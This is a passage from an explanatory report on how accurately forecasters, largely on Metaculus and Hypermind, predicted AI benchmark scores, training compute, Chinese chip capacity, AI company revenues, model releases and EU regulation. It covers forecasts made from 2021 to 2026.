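This seems to conflict with Prieto's finding that the forecasts only narrowly beat chance, even though the tournament's questions probably made up most of Metaculus's 88 questions. The measures reward different things. Suppose a forecaster is certain that the answer lies exactly halfway along the range, and it turns out to be 55% of the way along. The forecast gets an excellent CRPS of 0.05 but a terrible log score, because it put no probability on the true answer. Many of the benchmark forecasts had a milder form of this error, being too narrow and slightly too low. They would have been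 fine as rough figures but misleading about how likely a surprise was.

### Hypermind's larger miss

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt's research group started a separate forecasting contest on Hypermind, which was not part of the run that Open Philanthropy had paid for. Each question had a $5,000 prize pool, and participants predicted the best results on four benchmarks for each June from 2022 to 2025. Steinhardt (2022), in *AI Forecasting One Year In*, reported on the first year:

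| Benchmark | Task | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | Mathematics problems | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | Multiple-choice exam | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Something Something v2 | Recognising actions in video | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| Adversarial CIFAR-10 | Recognising images altered to fool the model | 70.4% | 66.6% |

The results for MATH and MMLU were in the far tail of the forecast distributions. The best MATH score was 6.9% when the contest began, and forecasters expected it to almost double, but it rose sevenfold. Progress on the fourth benchmark, which measures how well a model resists deliberate deception, was a little slower than expected.

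The MATH result came out on the day the question resolved. The forecasters would have looked much better if the deadline had been one day earlier. Hypermind's software also limited how wide some distributions could be. Eli Lifland, a forecaster who took part, thought this might be why the MMLU result fell outside the range the crowd considered 90% likely.

These excuses do not explain the error in the MATH forecast. Steinhardt had paid Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with a strong record, about $2,500 for a separate forecast using software without those limits. AI's score in June 2022 was around the 75th percentile of the group's forecast for 2026. Steinhardt himself was surprised by how high Hypermind's MATH forecasts were when they first appeared, and he thinks most machine learning researchers would have done worse.

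The Hypermind crowd and the tournament's forecasters made the same kind of mistake, but their errors were very different in size. The best models already got about 87% of ImageNet's photographs right, which left little room for a large error, while a new technique could raise a low record on a new benchmark several times over.

The forecasts had improved a year later. *AI Forecasting Two Years In* (Steinhardt, 2023) compared several groups' predictions for June 2023. Steinhardt's own guesses were a little too high on MATH and too low on MMLU. Metaculus users had been slightly more optimistic, and Steinhardt judged their forecasts slightly better overall. Hypermind's crowd again did worse on MMLU, despite forecasting a month later.

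### Do forecasters still underestimate AI?

The evidence from 2025 and 2026 comes mostly from outside Metaculus, and it varies with who was asked. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* (2026) covers a survey of 421 people, many of them early in their careers in AI. Half expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030. The respondents' median forecasts for the end of 2025 were nearly exact on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems (40%, against a result of 40.7%), and on a test of machine learning research. They were too low on computer use, much too low on cybersecurity (62%, against a result of 82%), and too high on a software engineering benchmark.

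These forecasters were less accurate on questions that weren't about benchmarks. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have a combined annualised revenue of $16 billion, but it reached $30.4 billion. Part of the error came from an outdated starting figure in the survey, but Epoch AI calculates that typical growth assumptions would have been too low even with the correct figure. The respondents also expected 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem, about three times the actual share. These results partly reversed the pattern Prieto described, in which benchmark results were surprising and economic measures fell short of expectations.

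People who expected extremely rapid change were too optimistic. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared actual progress with their own scenario, AI 2027, in which AI takes over its own development within a few years. They found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and by July 2026 they had raised that estimate to about 75%.

Most other forecasters underestimated AI progress, according to *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026). Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI, reviewed 18 months of forecasts by several groups, including superforecasters (generalists with excellent forecasting records), AI experts and the public. He found that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, experts did somewhat better, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic.

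Some of the misses were large. In 2025 Todd joined LEAP, a forecasting panel, and predicted that AI would reach 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026. His forecast was more optimistic than most of the panel's, but models reached 94% by September. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, and by Todd's count they passed that figure in July. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast for when AI would solve a famous open mathematics problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, was about 2054. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved one of these problems in September 2026.

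Todd gives two reasons for underestimating the pace of progress. In early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so many of Todd's forecasts assumed a pace between the old and new rates. Todd also misjudged how benchmark scores grow. Low scores tend to multiply, so a model that has gone from 2% to 4% may next go from 10% to 20%, not from 10% to 12%. The same mistake would explain much of the Hypermind crowd's error on MATH.

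Todd's review is less systematic than Prieto's. It mostly compares single-number forecasts with outcomes, and the forecasts all depended on the same acceleration, so their errors are not independent. Forecasters were also right to expect little effect on employment and economic growth so far. Still, the benchmark errors are in the same direction as those of 2021 and 2022, and they are too large for a badly timed paper to explain.

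The tournament's long-range forecasts could eventually provide a better test, but nobody appears to have published a follow-up to Prieto's analysis. Metaculus responded to that analysis by opening a question on how far its community would continue to underestimate progress on AI benchmarks.

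## What have forecasters been asked about computing power, chips and spending?

Compute suits forecasting questions because researchers can measure training runs from 2012 and 2030 in the same unit, FLOP, whereas a benchmark stops being useful once models answer nearly everything correctly. The Metaculus question series *AI Training and Compute* has 23 questions on the cost and supply of compute and on the size and design of large models.

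Several models of AI progress also take compute as an input. One is the Direct Approach, from the research institute Epoch AI. Its inputs include the cost of the largest training run in 2023 and how fast such spending grows. *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* compares these figures with forecasts from the XPT, a 2022 tournament about threats to humanity. Forecasters in the tournament predicted spending on the largest AI experiment by 2024, 2030 and 2050. The researcher Ajeya Cotra's model of AI timelines uses similar inputs.

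The effect of a given amount of compute on the world is much harder to predict. In Metaculus' *Before the first year in which GWP growth exceeds 30%*, eight forecasters estimated the size of the largest training run before the world economy first grows by more than 30% in a year. Their median was 5.5×10³⁰ FLOP, but the middle half of the distribution ran from about 4×10²⁸ to 10³⁹, a factor of roughly 27 billion.

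Governments use compute thresholds to decide which models to regulate. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecasts how many models will exceed two of them, 10²⁵ FLOP in the EU's AI Act and 10²⁶ in a US framework from 2025. Legal thresholds give forecasters a clear line, but a government can abolish them. In Metaculus' *Will the US government deem that an AI model has been trained* (2024), 32 forecasters gave a 90% chance that the government would determine before 2026 that a model had been trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. Metaculus annulled the question on January 20, 2025, probably because President Trump revoked the executive order behind the US reporting threshold that same day.

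### What each measure leaves out

The number of operations in the largest training run measures the computation that went into one model. It excludes earlier experiments, the compute later used to answer users' requests, and improvements in algorithms that get more out of each operation. Developers often keep the figure secret, so Epoch AI estimates it from the model's design and data, or from the chips and how long they ran. According to *Large Scale AI Models*, Epoch AI's "confident" estimates are accurate to within a factor of 3, its "likely" ones to within a factor of 10, and its "speculative" ones to within a factor of 30.

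Price-performance, in operations per second per dollar, measures how much computing power a fixed budget buys. Metaculus' *What will be the average top price performance (in G3D Mark /$)* had 111 forecasters, a large number for a hardware question, but it uses a graphics test score in place of operations per second. Laboratories train models on data-centre chips, which differ from graphics cards in memory, connections and price, so a graphics card can become better value for games without making AI cheaper.

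In Metaculus' *What will the performance be of the top-performing supercomputer (in exaFLOPS)*, 51 forecasters expected the leader of the TOP500, a public ranking of supercomputers published twice a year, to reach 52 exaFLOPS (5.2×10¹⁹ operations per second) in June 2030. The middle half ran from about 21 to 136. Forecasts of the TOP500 leader are less informative about AI than they once were, because owners have to submit their machines for the list and AI companies have little reason to do so. Epoch AI found that the most expensive machine in its data in June 2022 was Frontier, a US government system that cost $200 million. By June 2025 it was Colossus, which belongs to the AI company xAI and has more than $7 billion of hardware.

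Training cost is easier to compare with a company's revenue, but it depends on accounting choices. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* counts only the part of a cluster's cost that falls within the training period. About half of that goes on GPUs (the chips that do most of the calculation) and the rest on other hardware and energy. By this measure, costs have grown 2.4-fold a year, to hundreds of millions of dollars for the most advanced models. A company's total spending is much larger. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion for the third quarter of 2026.

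Chip sales show how much new computing capacity is added worldwide, and listed companies have to report their revenue. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to the same Epoch AI page, but sales do not show who uses the chips. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that OpenAI used only about 10% to 15% of the world's operational AI compute at the end of 2025. Revenue also changes with prices and trade rules. Fortune (2025) reported that in August 2025 Nvidia, the leading AI chipmaker, left China out of its sales forecast even though its quarterly revenue had risen 56% in a year, to $46.7 billion.

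Some questions are about model size. *Will a 100 trillion parameter deep learning model be trained before 2026?* (Matthew_Barnett, 2020) drew 203 forecasters, whose final forecast was 90%, and it resolved Yes in March 2022. Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model. In some designs only a few of them work on any one input, so a developer can make the total enormous at modest cost. In late 2025, the forecast stood at 15% on a companion question limited to "dense" models, which use all their parameters for every input.

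Metaculus has resolved parts of three multi-year questions on compute and spending: *What will be the maximum compute (in petaFLOPS-days)*, *What will the most expensive AI training run be*, and *How large will the largest cluster used to train an AI model be*.

| First date resolved | Median forecast | Middle half | Result | Forecasters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest run (petaFLOPS-days) | 16,980 | 7,718–37,330 | 13,500 | 43 |
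| Costliest run ($ million) | 127.7 | 60.3–213.7 | 178 | 17 |
| Largest cluster (GPUs) | 27,900 | 23,650–33,550 | 50,900 | 7 |

The forecast for the largest run was a little too high, in line with the AI Progress Tournament's general error on compute. The other two were too low, and the cluster forecast was also far too narrow, though it came from only seven people.

The numbers soon reached or passed the upper limits Metaculus had set. The cost question stops at $1 billion, and the median for its last date had already reached that limit. The cluster question stops at 300,000 GPUs, and by late 2025 the figure for that year was higher. Once most of the probability lies above the limit, the forecast no longer shows how large the crowd expects the number to be.

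### Forecasting Our World in Data

Some of the longest-range compute forecasts come from Metaculus' *Forecasting Our World in Data*, which is mostly about other subjects, such as population, poverty, nuclear weapons and chicken farming. In 2022 the FTX Future Fund, a philanthropic fund linked to the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, gave Metaculus a grant to forecast 30 measures tracked by Our World in Data, a website of global statistics. Three of the 30 questions concern computing power or AI spending: the compute used in the largest AI training run, the speed of the fastest supercomputer, and the total yearly investment in AI companies.

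Forecasters answered each question for 2023, 2025, 2032, 2052 and 2122. Metaculus offered $8,000 for accuracy on the 2023 answers and another $8,000 for 2025. For the three later years it offered $4,000 for good comments. The AI Progress Tournament had offered nothing for its most distant answers. Comments can be judged without waiting for the outcome, although a persuasive argument can still lead to a bad forecast.

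The public questions had 19 forecasters on average. Metaculus also engaged about 20 Pro Forecasters and gave them 20 questions, including all three on compute and investment. At least ten Pro Forecasters answered each question.

One Pro explained that they forecast supercomputer speeds by extrapolating from the 2022 record of 1.1×10¹⁸ operations per second. For the median, they used the average growth since 2011, which was 1.53-fold a year. For the 75th percentile, they used the faster average since 1993, which was 1.74-fold. For the 25th percentile, they assumed 1.3-fold growth for the later dates. Over ten years, these rates give a median of 7.7×10¹⁹ for 2032, with 25th and 75th percentiles of 1.5×10¹⁹ and 2.8×10²⁰.

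The Pro then checked whether budgets would grow fast enough to pay for such machines. If a dollar buys 1.35 times as much computing each year, budgets must grow by about 13% a year for speeds to grow 1.53-fold annually (1.53 ÷ 1.35 = 1.13), and by about 29% for speeds to grow 1.74-fold. The Pro's own estimates of the required budget growth were higher, at 20% and 40%, and the Pro found 20% more believable.

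The Metaculus summary sometimes makes one person's view look like the group's. For example, it gives a 20% chance that a machine capable of 10²¹ operations per second will be on the list in 2032, as if forecasters in general thought so, but the same number appears later in a quotation from a single participant.

The investment question relied on an unstable definition of "AI company". Pros thought that nearly every sizeable company would use AI by 2052, so the term could mean almost anything, and they expected the 2052 and 2122 parts to resolve as ambiguous, at least in theory. The compute question avoids this problem because the meaning of "operation" will not have changed by 2122.

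### From a growth rate to a forecast distribution

The Our World in Data question on the largest training run, Metaculus' *What will be the highest estimated computation (in FLOP)* (2022), opened that October, and 98 people had forecast on it by mid-2026. The highest estimate in 2022 was for Minerva, a Google language model trained to solve mathematics problems. Its training probably used about 2.7×10²⁴ FLOP, because that matches the 31,700 petaFLOPS-days that Metaculus recorded as the second result of its older question on the largest run.

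The Pros expected the largest run to double about every ten months for at least the next few years. There are 1.2 such periods in a year, so this means growth of 2^1.2, or 2.3-fold, per year. A forecast for three years after Minerva, in mid-2025, would be:

2.7×10²⁴ × 2.3³ ≈ 3.3×10²⁵ FLOP

This is a single number, and Metaculus needs a distribution. The main uncertainty is about the growth rate, and an error in the rate compounds every year. Equal steps up and down should therefore be equal multiples, which is what a logarithmic scale provides. Suppose a forecaster sees a one-in-four chance that growth will be slower than 1.5-fold a year and a one-in-four chance that it will be faster than 3.5-fold. The quartiles are then:

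2.7×10²⁴ × 1.5³ ≈ 9×10²⁴ FLOP

2.7×10²⁴ × 3.5³ ≈ 1.2×10²⁶ FLOP

The lower quartile, median and upper quartile are about 10^24.97, 10^25.52 and 10^26.07. These exponents are evenly spaced, so a bell curve on the logarithmic scale fits them well. The quartiles of a bell curve lie 0.67 standard deviations from its centre, so the standard deviation is 0.55 ÷ 0.67, or about 0.82 powers of ten. On an ordinary scale, the same curve would have a long tail towards high values.

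The latest published estimate of the largest run is Epoch AI's figure of about 5×10²⁶ FLOP for Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025. That is about 10^26.7, or 1.4 standard deviations above the centre of the example forecast, which would have given only a 7% chance to a result at least that high. The example's spread is invented, but its growth rate came from the Pros and was much too slow. From Minerva to Grok 4 the record rose about 180-fold, doubling roughly every five months rather than every ten, as the Pros' rate implied.

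The wider Metaculus crowd did better over a shorter period. Metaculus shows a closing median of 2×10²⁵ FLOP, with quartiles of 1.3×10²⁵ and 3×10²⁵, for what appears to be the 2023 part of the question. The median equals Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4, but OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, so forecasters may have been reacting to it.

The crowd's 2030 forecast on the older question about the largest training run already looks too low. Metaculus closed the question in March 2025 and plans to finish resolving it on December 31, 2030. The median for that date was 71.9 million petaFLOPS-days, or 6×10²⁷ FLOP, and the middle half ran from 6×10²⁶ to about 10²⁹ FLOP. Grok 4 nearly reached the lower quartile four months after the question closed. From there, the record would need to grow only about 1.6-fold a year to reach the median by the end of 2030.

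Epoch AI's *Training compute of frontier AI models* recommends starting extrapolations from growth of four to five times a year, before adjusting for bottlenecks. Even fourfold growth would bring the record to about 10³⁰ FLOP by the end of 2030. Bottlenecks could make the figure much lower. Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030* examined constraints such as electricity and chip supply and judged runs of 2×10²⁹ FLOP feasible by 2030, which is still twice the crowd's upper quartile.

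There are decent reasons to expect a slowdown. Epoch AI found that longer training runs have supplied about a third of the growth since 2018, and runs are approaching a practical limit of around nine months. Developers could compensate by using more chips, but Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* projects that the largest models of 2030 will require investments of hundreds of billions of dollars if current trends continue. The crowd's median implies a severe slowdown that starts almost immediately.

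Forecasts about the largest training run may be hard to judge. In September 2026 Epoch AI still listed Grok 4 as the largest known run, although fivefold yearly growth would have produced one of about 3×10²⁷ FLOP by then. Growth may have slowed, or developers may have stopped disclosing enough for outsiders to estimate the size of their runs. RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* (2025) reduces the problem by asking only whether a run will reach 10²⁷ FLOP before June 2027. Judges then need to know only whether the largest run reached that threshold, so an estimate that is wrong by a factor of 3 may be good enough.

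### The Chinese AI Chips Tournament

Metaculus has also asked about which countries can attempt the largest training runs. On December 6, 2023, it launched the Chinese AI Chips Tournament with the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), which works on risks from advanced AI. Erich Grunewald, a researcher at IAPS, developed the questions. He also wrote a primer with Chris Phenicie, an independent researcher, so that forecasters without a background in semiconductors could take part.

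The tournament had no prize money. It has 27 questions and runs until January 2033, according to Metaculus' *Chinese AI Chips* (2023). A second round opened on January 11, 2024, with broader questions about Chinese AI capabilities.

The organisers wanted to know how Chinese AI systems would compare with those of laboratories such as OpenAI, and whether China would sanction large-scale chip smuggling. Both depend on how well China can replace a supply chain spread across Germany, Japan, the Netherlands, South Korea, Taiwan and the United States. Grunewald's questions cover this chain from the factory to the finished model. *Metaculus Launches Chinese AI Chips Tournament* (christian and Aldred, 2023) gives examples, including whether a Chinese firm will market an extreme ultraviolet lithography machine, which prints the finest circuits on chips, before 2033, and whether a Chinese foundry (chip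 factory) will win 20% of the world semiconductor market before the same date.

Metaculus' *Will a Chinese firm make a large order* (2024), a question from the second round, concerned AI chips from the US or its allies and had a deadline at the end of 2026. It had 29 forecasters and resolved Yes with the community prediction at 50%. Forecasters disagreed widely, with the middle half of forecasts running from 22% to 75%. The baseline score was −11.3, which means the community prediction must have been below 50% for part of the time. It had earlier stood at 31% to 33%.

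Forecasters were closer on two questions about cloud computing, which lets a developer rent chips in someone else's data centre. On will_aldred's *Will the US restrict Chinese AI developers' access to US cloud compute* (2024), which had a deadline at the end of that year, the 48 forecasters ended at 1%, and the answer was No. In Metaculus' *If at least one frontier AI model has been trained by a Chinese firm* (2024), 26 forecasters gave a 15% chance that a Chinese frontier model would have used US cloud compute before 2025, and that also resolved No. Metaculus did not annul the question, so it presumably accepted that a Chinese firm had trained a frontier model in time.

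*How much of Nvidia's quarterly 2024 revenue (FY 2025) will come from China* (DerMannOhneEigenschaften, 2023) covered four quarters, had only 16 forecasters and resolved in March 2025. It was easy to settle because the answer comes from company accounts. But forecasting Nvidia's sales in China means forecasting trade policy as well as demand. In 2025, for example, the company warned investors about scrutiny from Washington and Beijing.

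*When will a Chinese AI Lab train a model with at least* (dschwarz and will_aldred, 2023), a related question from outside the tournament, set the threshold at a tenth of GPT-4's compute. It attracted only 13 forecasters. Their last median was July 3, 2024, and Metaculus resolved the question as May 28, five weeks earlier.

IAPS intended the tournament to support its own research and, through that, to improve US policy. Neither the tournament page nor the launch announcement names a report, briefing or decision that would use the forecasts. A think tank can benefit from writing questions even if it never cites the answers, because it has to define terms such as "large order" precisely. That benefit is hard to observe, though, and does not depend on the forecasts' accuracy.

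### Forecasts and the November 2026 chip rule

The US later acted on much the same loophole that the cloud questions concerned. Chinese laboratories had been using Nvidia chips in overseas data centres without importing them. Under a rule that took effect on November 19, 2026, advanced AI chips require a licence if they are in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* by the law firm Morrison Foerster (November 2026). The forecasters who gave new restrictions a 1% chance before 2025 were right about the deadline, but a broadly similar policy arrived less than two years after it, so anyone who took the 1% to mean that such a policy was unlikely ever to come would have been misled.

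Two of the tournament's open questions have deadlines at the end of 2026. On *Will a Chinese firm make a large order of domestic AI chips*, 38 Metaculus forecasters gave a 95% chance, which later rose to 99%. Forecasters were less sure that a Chinese frontier model would have been trained mainly on Chinese chips. That forecast was 54% with 22 forecasters, and later rose to 71%. Both figures predate the rule.

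The rule gives Chinese developers a stronger reason to use domestic chips, but it should hardly affect this forecast, because only six weeks remained before the deadline and frontier training runs typically take months. The rule may have a larger effect on how big Chinese models can get. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, a data centre in Inner Mongolia that uses chips from the Chinese company Huawei has 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest AI data centre. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, November 2026) cites unnamed sources who say that the Chinese laboratory Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses overseas access entirely.

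One long-range forecast looks badly out of date. Metaculus asks how much more compute the largest AI model from a non-authoritarian country will have used than the largest from an authoritarian one at the start of 2030. By mid-2026, the estimate from 28 forecasters was 3.6×10²⁵ FLOP. That is about 7% of what Grok 4 used in 2025, so the forecast can be right only if the two models use almost the same amount of compute. The estimate may well date from when 3.6×10²⁵ FLOP was an enormous training run.

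Some of the tournament's forecasts for the 2030s depend more on manufacturing than on who may rent chips. *Will any of the following Western AI chip makers have any of...* (DerMannOhneEigenschaften, 2023) asks whether these companies will have any of their AI chips made in China before 2033. In October 2025, its 35 forecasters gave AMD, Nvidia and Google a 5% chance each. At the same time, 56 forecasters gave a 70% chance that a Chinese foundry would reach 20% of the world semiconductor market before 2033. The two forecasts are compatible because the world market includes simpler chips for cars and appliances, which China can make without the most advanced machines.

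## What have forecasters been asked about AI companies, model releases and regulation?

Metaculus has asked many questions about AI companies and governments in three series, which all started from other people's ideas, and in a yearly contest held with a blog. These questions depend on terms such as "revenue", "frontier model" and "safety law", whose meanings are much less stable than that of a unit like FLOP.

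### Three series and a contest

Metaculus' *Future of AI* (2024) series opened on January 31, 2024, with questions about frontier models (the most capable models of their time), laboratories' safety teams and the EU's AI Act. It builds on a list of key questions by the firm Arb Research, and some of its questions were already on the site when it opened. The series runs until 2048, although one of its questions about companies, by will_aldred (2024), stays open until 2100.

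In July 2026 Metaculus listed 20 questions in the series, too few to judge accuracy even if all had resolved. If forecasters correctly gave each of 20 independent events a 70% chance, about 14 would happen, but anything from 10 to 18 would be unsurprising. If the forecasters were much less accurate, and events they gave a 70% chance happened only 55% of the time, the number would still usually fall in that range.

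Metaculus' *Understanding AI With Timothy B. Lee* (2024) took questions from Lee's newsletter, which covers AI models, technology companies' strategies and the law. Besides the GPT-5 question, the launch announcement mentioned questions on how many US states would have Waymo's driverless taxis and which laboratory would lead on MMLU in 2025. Metaculus counted 12 questions in the series in March 2025 and 7 in July 2026.

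The AI 2027 series is based on a scenario published in April 2025. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes a future in which AI agents begin to automate AI research in 2027, setting off an arms race between the US and China. Kokotajlo and colleagues considered 2027 the most likely single year for this, but their median estimates were somewhat later. *Forecast AI 2027* (ChristianWilliams, 2025), posted on June 12, 2025, announced questions on the scenario's milestones in AI capabilities, geopolitics and government oversight. Kokotajlo and colleagues gave input on the questions, and the series had 16 by July 2026. Many of the milestones are due well before the scenario's climax, so forecasters can check whether events are matching it.

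Astral Codex Ten is a blog by Scott Alexander, who co-wrote the scenario. Its contest with Metaculus covers politics and culture as well as AI. The blog's readers suggested all the questions for 2026, and ten readers shared $3,000 for the best ones. Under the rules in Astral Codex Ten's *ACX/Metaculus Prediction Contest 2026*, only the forecasts standing on January 17 count towards the $10,000 prize pool, so entrants have to forecast up to a year ahead and can't improve their rank by following later news.

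The contest draws far more people than the series do. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 419* (2026) reports that the 2025 contest had 2,975 participants and that a bot finished ninth. Astral Codex Ten's *Suggest Questions For Metaculus/ACX Forecasting Contest* reports more than 4,500 forecasters and 33 questions for what seems to be the same contest. The higher count may include people who joined after the deadline.

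Many entrants are newcomers, and not all of them read the criteria. One commenter on Astral Codex Ten asked whether a human composition with an AI singer counted as an "AI created song", and put the chance of a hit anywhere from 5% to 80% depending on the answer. Another reader replied that the rules were on the question's page. Even questions with clear rules can be annulled. Metaculus annulled a 2025 contest question about an AI placing a Starbucks order.

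### Companies: safety teams, revenue and valuations

Metaculus opened *Will there be a leading AI lab with no internal safety team* (2024) in March 2024, with parts for 2026, 2030 and 2036. The forecast for 2026 was 63% in January 2025 and 64% that September, when there were 35 forecasters. The 2026 part had resolved Yes by June 2026, with 41 forecasters. A constant forecast of 63% would have earned a baseline score of about 33.

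The result could mean that a laboratory disbanded its safety team, or that a company that never had one joined the leaders. Forecasters seem to expect the situation to be temporary, since they gave it only a 28% chance for 2030 and 20% for 2036.

A company's reasons are even harder to observe. In *Will the listed AI companies/labs pause any of their models*, jleibowich and will_aldred (2023) asked whether Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind would pause a model before 2025 because they had detected dangerous capabilities. Fifty-two forecasters took part, and Metaculus resolved the question No for all three companies in January 2025. If a company delays a model without giving a reason, outsiders cannot tell whether it detected dangerous capabilities, so the No mainly shows that there was no public evidence of such a pause.

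Metaculus also asked how such restraint would affect the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI). In the conditional question *3 AI labs constrain capabilities before 2026?*, 15 forecasters predicted AGI in May 2030 if three laboratories held back and in April 2028 if they did not. The laboratories did not hold back, so Metaculus annulled the 2030 forecast, and the two-year difference cannot be checked.

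Metaculus' *What will be the sum of OpenAI, Anthropic, and xAI's publicly reported* (2024) covered the companies' combined annualised revenues by the end of 2025. In March 2025, nine forecasters had a median of $17.5 billion, with half of the probability between $11.1 billion and $28.3 billion. Epoch AI later put the total at $30.4 billion. The forecasters had assigned a 12% probability to a total between $28.3 billion and $40 billion. That interval makes up about 17% of the question's logarithmic range, so their forecast would have scored slightly worse there than one that spread probability evenly across the whole range. Nine people are too few to show much about the wider crowd, but the much larger survey that Epoch AI analysed made nearly the same mistake.

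A company's annualised run rate is usually its latest month's revenue multiplied by 12, but companies differ in what they include. In September 2026 many outlets reported OpenAI's run rate as $70 billion. Axios reported in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (October 2026) that this figure included the full value of sales through partners, which Anthropic also counts. If a cloud company sells $100 of access to an OpenAI model and passes on $20, OpenAI's revenue is $100 by this method, or $20 if only OpenAI's share is counted. The forecasting company FutureSearch starts from the lower figure, nearly $50 billion, in its forecast for mid-2027, *What will OpenAI's annualized run-rate revenue (ARR) be*.

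The figure also depends on the period measured. OpenAI's revenue for the whole third quarter was about $10 billion, or $40 billion a year. Annualizing only the last month would give a higher figure, because the company was growing so fast that the month was well above the quarter's average. Depending on a question's wording, OpenAI's yearly revenue that autumn could have been $40 billion, $50 billion or $70 billion. Asking for the "publicly reported" figure gives the resolver something to look up, but a question that came due in late September, shortly before the correction, might have resolved at $70 billion.

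These differences could decide how one of the AI 2027 questions resolves. IY (2025) asked whether OpenAI, DeepMind or Anthropic would have revenue of at least $100 billion in 2027. The prediction was 82.5% when Metaculus' *Will OpenAI, DeepMind, or Anthropic have revenue of at least $100B* (2025) had only two forecasters. It later fell, and in September 2025 Metaculus ran a question on whether it would be above 45% a week later. By November it was 50.2%, with 85 forecasters. Revenue has grown so much since then that the first two forecasters may well have been closer than the later forecast.

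Questions about valuations have a different problem, because private companies have no daily share price. Metaculus opened *Which year will OpenAI, DeepMind, or Anthropic first reach a valuation* (2025) on the same day as IY's question, with a threshold of $1 trillion. In September 2025, Metaculus showed a 20.1% chance for 2026 and 32.6% for 2027. By about the end of October, when the press reported that OpenAI might list its shares at a valuation of $1 trillion, the chance for 2026 had risen to 47.2%. In November it was 44.8%, with 73 forecasters.

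The following July, Dina (2026) reported in *Anthropic hits a $1.2T valuation, overtaking OpenAI* that private trades in Anthropic's shares implied a value of $1.2 trillion, though almost nobody was willing to sell. It is debatable whether a price from so few trades amounts to a valuation. There was little room for dispute after Anthropic went public in November, as Bonifacic (2026) reported in *Anthropic is now a public company worth more than $1 trillion*. The answer is 2026 either way, but if Metaculus had asked for the month, it would have had to choose between the two events.

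### Releases: what counts as a new or frontier model?

Metaculus' *When will OpenAI announce GPT-5?* (2023) opened in March 2023 and drew 1,229 forecasters, about 11 times as many as the GPT-5 question in Lee's series. The larger question's final median was August 14, 2025, with half of the probability between July 30 and September 12. OpenAI announced the model and made it available on the same day, so both questions had the same answer. The larger crowd's median was a week late, slightly worse than the smaller crowd's. The larger question had a peer score of 59.2 but a baseline score of only 7.0, partly because it ended nine months before its planned close.

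These questions were easy to resolve because OpenAI called the model GPT-5. It is less clear whether the model was technically new. Lifland and Kokotajlo think that GPT-4o, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 probably all continue from the same base model, though OpenAI has not confirmed this. They also note that companies now update their models so often that saying one has "finished training" means little. A question about OpenAI's next base model might never have been resolved with certainty.

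A product name is a safer test, and Metaculus used one again in its question about the release of GPT-6. In late 2025, 16 forecasters gave a median release date of March 9, 2027, and a 25% chance of release before September 26, 2026. The median was too late, because *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra et al., October 2026) already reported test results for a model called GPT-6 Astra.

The word "frontier" causes more confusion in question titles than "new". Metaculus' *Will there be a frontier Chinese AI model before 2027?* (2024) opened on January 11, 2024, and resolved Yes on February 15, with 37 forecasters and a final forecast of 81%. On a related question, Metaculus put the first Chinese model with at least a tenth of GPT-4's compute at May 28, more than three months later. The January question must therefore have used a fairly loose definition of "frontier", or at least one that didn't require compute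 near GPT-4's level. People who read only the titles could reasonably have thought the two answers contradicted each other.

The scores on that question are almost useless as a measure of accuracy, because it ran for only 35 of its planned 1,085 days, or about 3%. A steady forecast of 81% earns about 70 baseline points over a full term if it proves correct, but here it could earn only about 2. The actual score was 2.0. In an average of baseline scores across questions, this correct forecast would count as barely better than a forecast of 50%.

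Metaculus' *Will there be an open-source LLM with the capabilities of GPT 4* was about open-source models, which anyone can download, and had a deadline at the end of 2026. It resolved Yes with 63 forecasters, a final forecast of 99%, a baseline score of 22.0 and a peer score of 1.5. The question's standard was fixed because GPT-4's abilities had stopped changing, so developers of open models only had to catch up with them.

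RyanBeck and colleagues asked whether a *frontier* open-source model would exist each January, a standard that kept rising as the best closed models improved. The first two parts resolved normally. In September 2025, with 125 forecasters, the prediction for January 2026 stood at 63.1%, but Metaculus annulled that part within about two months, before the date arrived. The problem must therefore have been with the question itself rather than missing evidence, and was most likely the definition of "frontier". In October 2023, the question writers had to decide how far behind the leaders an open model could be, and on which tests, without knowing which tests would still be useful two years later.

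### Regulation: passing a law and applying it

Forecasters followed the EU's AI Act through several stages. Metaculus' *Will the EU Parliament endorse a negotiating mandate for the AI Act* (2023) ran for 13 days in June. The final forecast from 33 people was 62%, and the Parliament endorsed the mandate. The baseline score was 36.6, about what a constant forecast of 64% would have earned. The peer score was only 0.7, since most forecasters agreed.

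PhilippSchoenegger (2021), in *When will the EU pass the AI Act?*, had asked about the whole process a year and a half earlier. The final median forecast, from 55 people, was May 30, 2024, nine days after the actual date. By the time of that forecast, the Parliament had approved the text and the law needed only a vote by the Council, which represents the member states, so the forecast is weak evidence of how well people had predicted the law in 2021.

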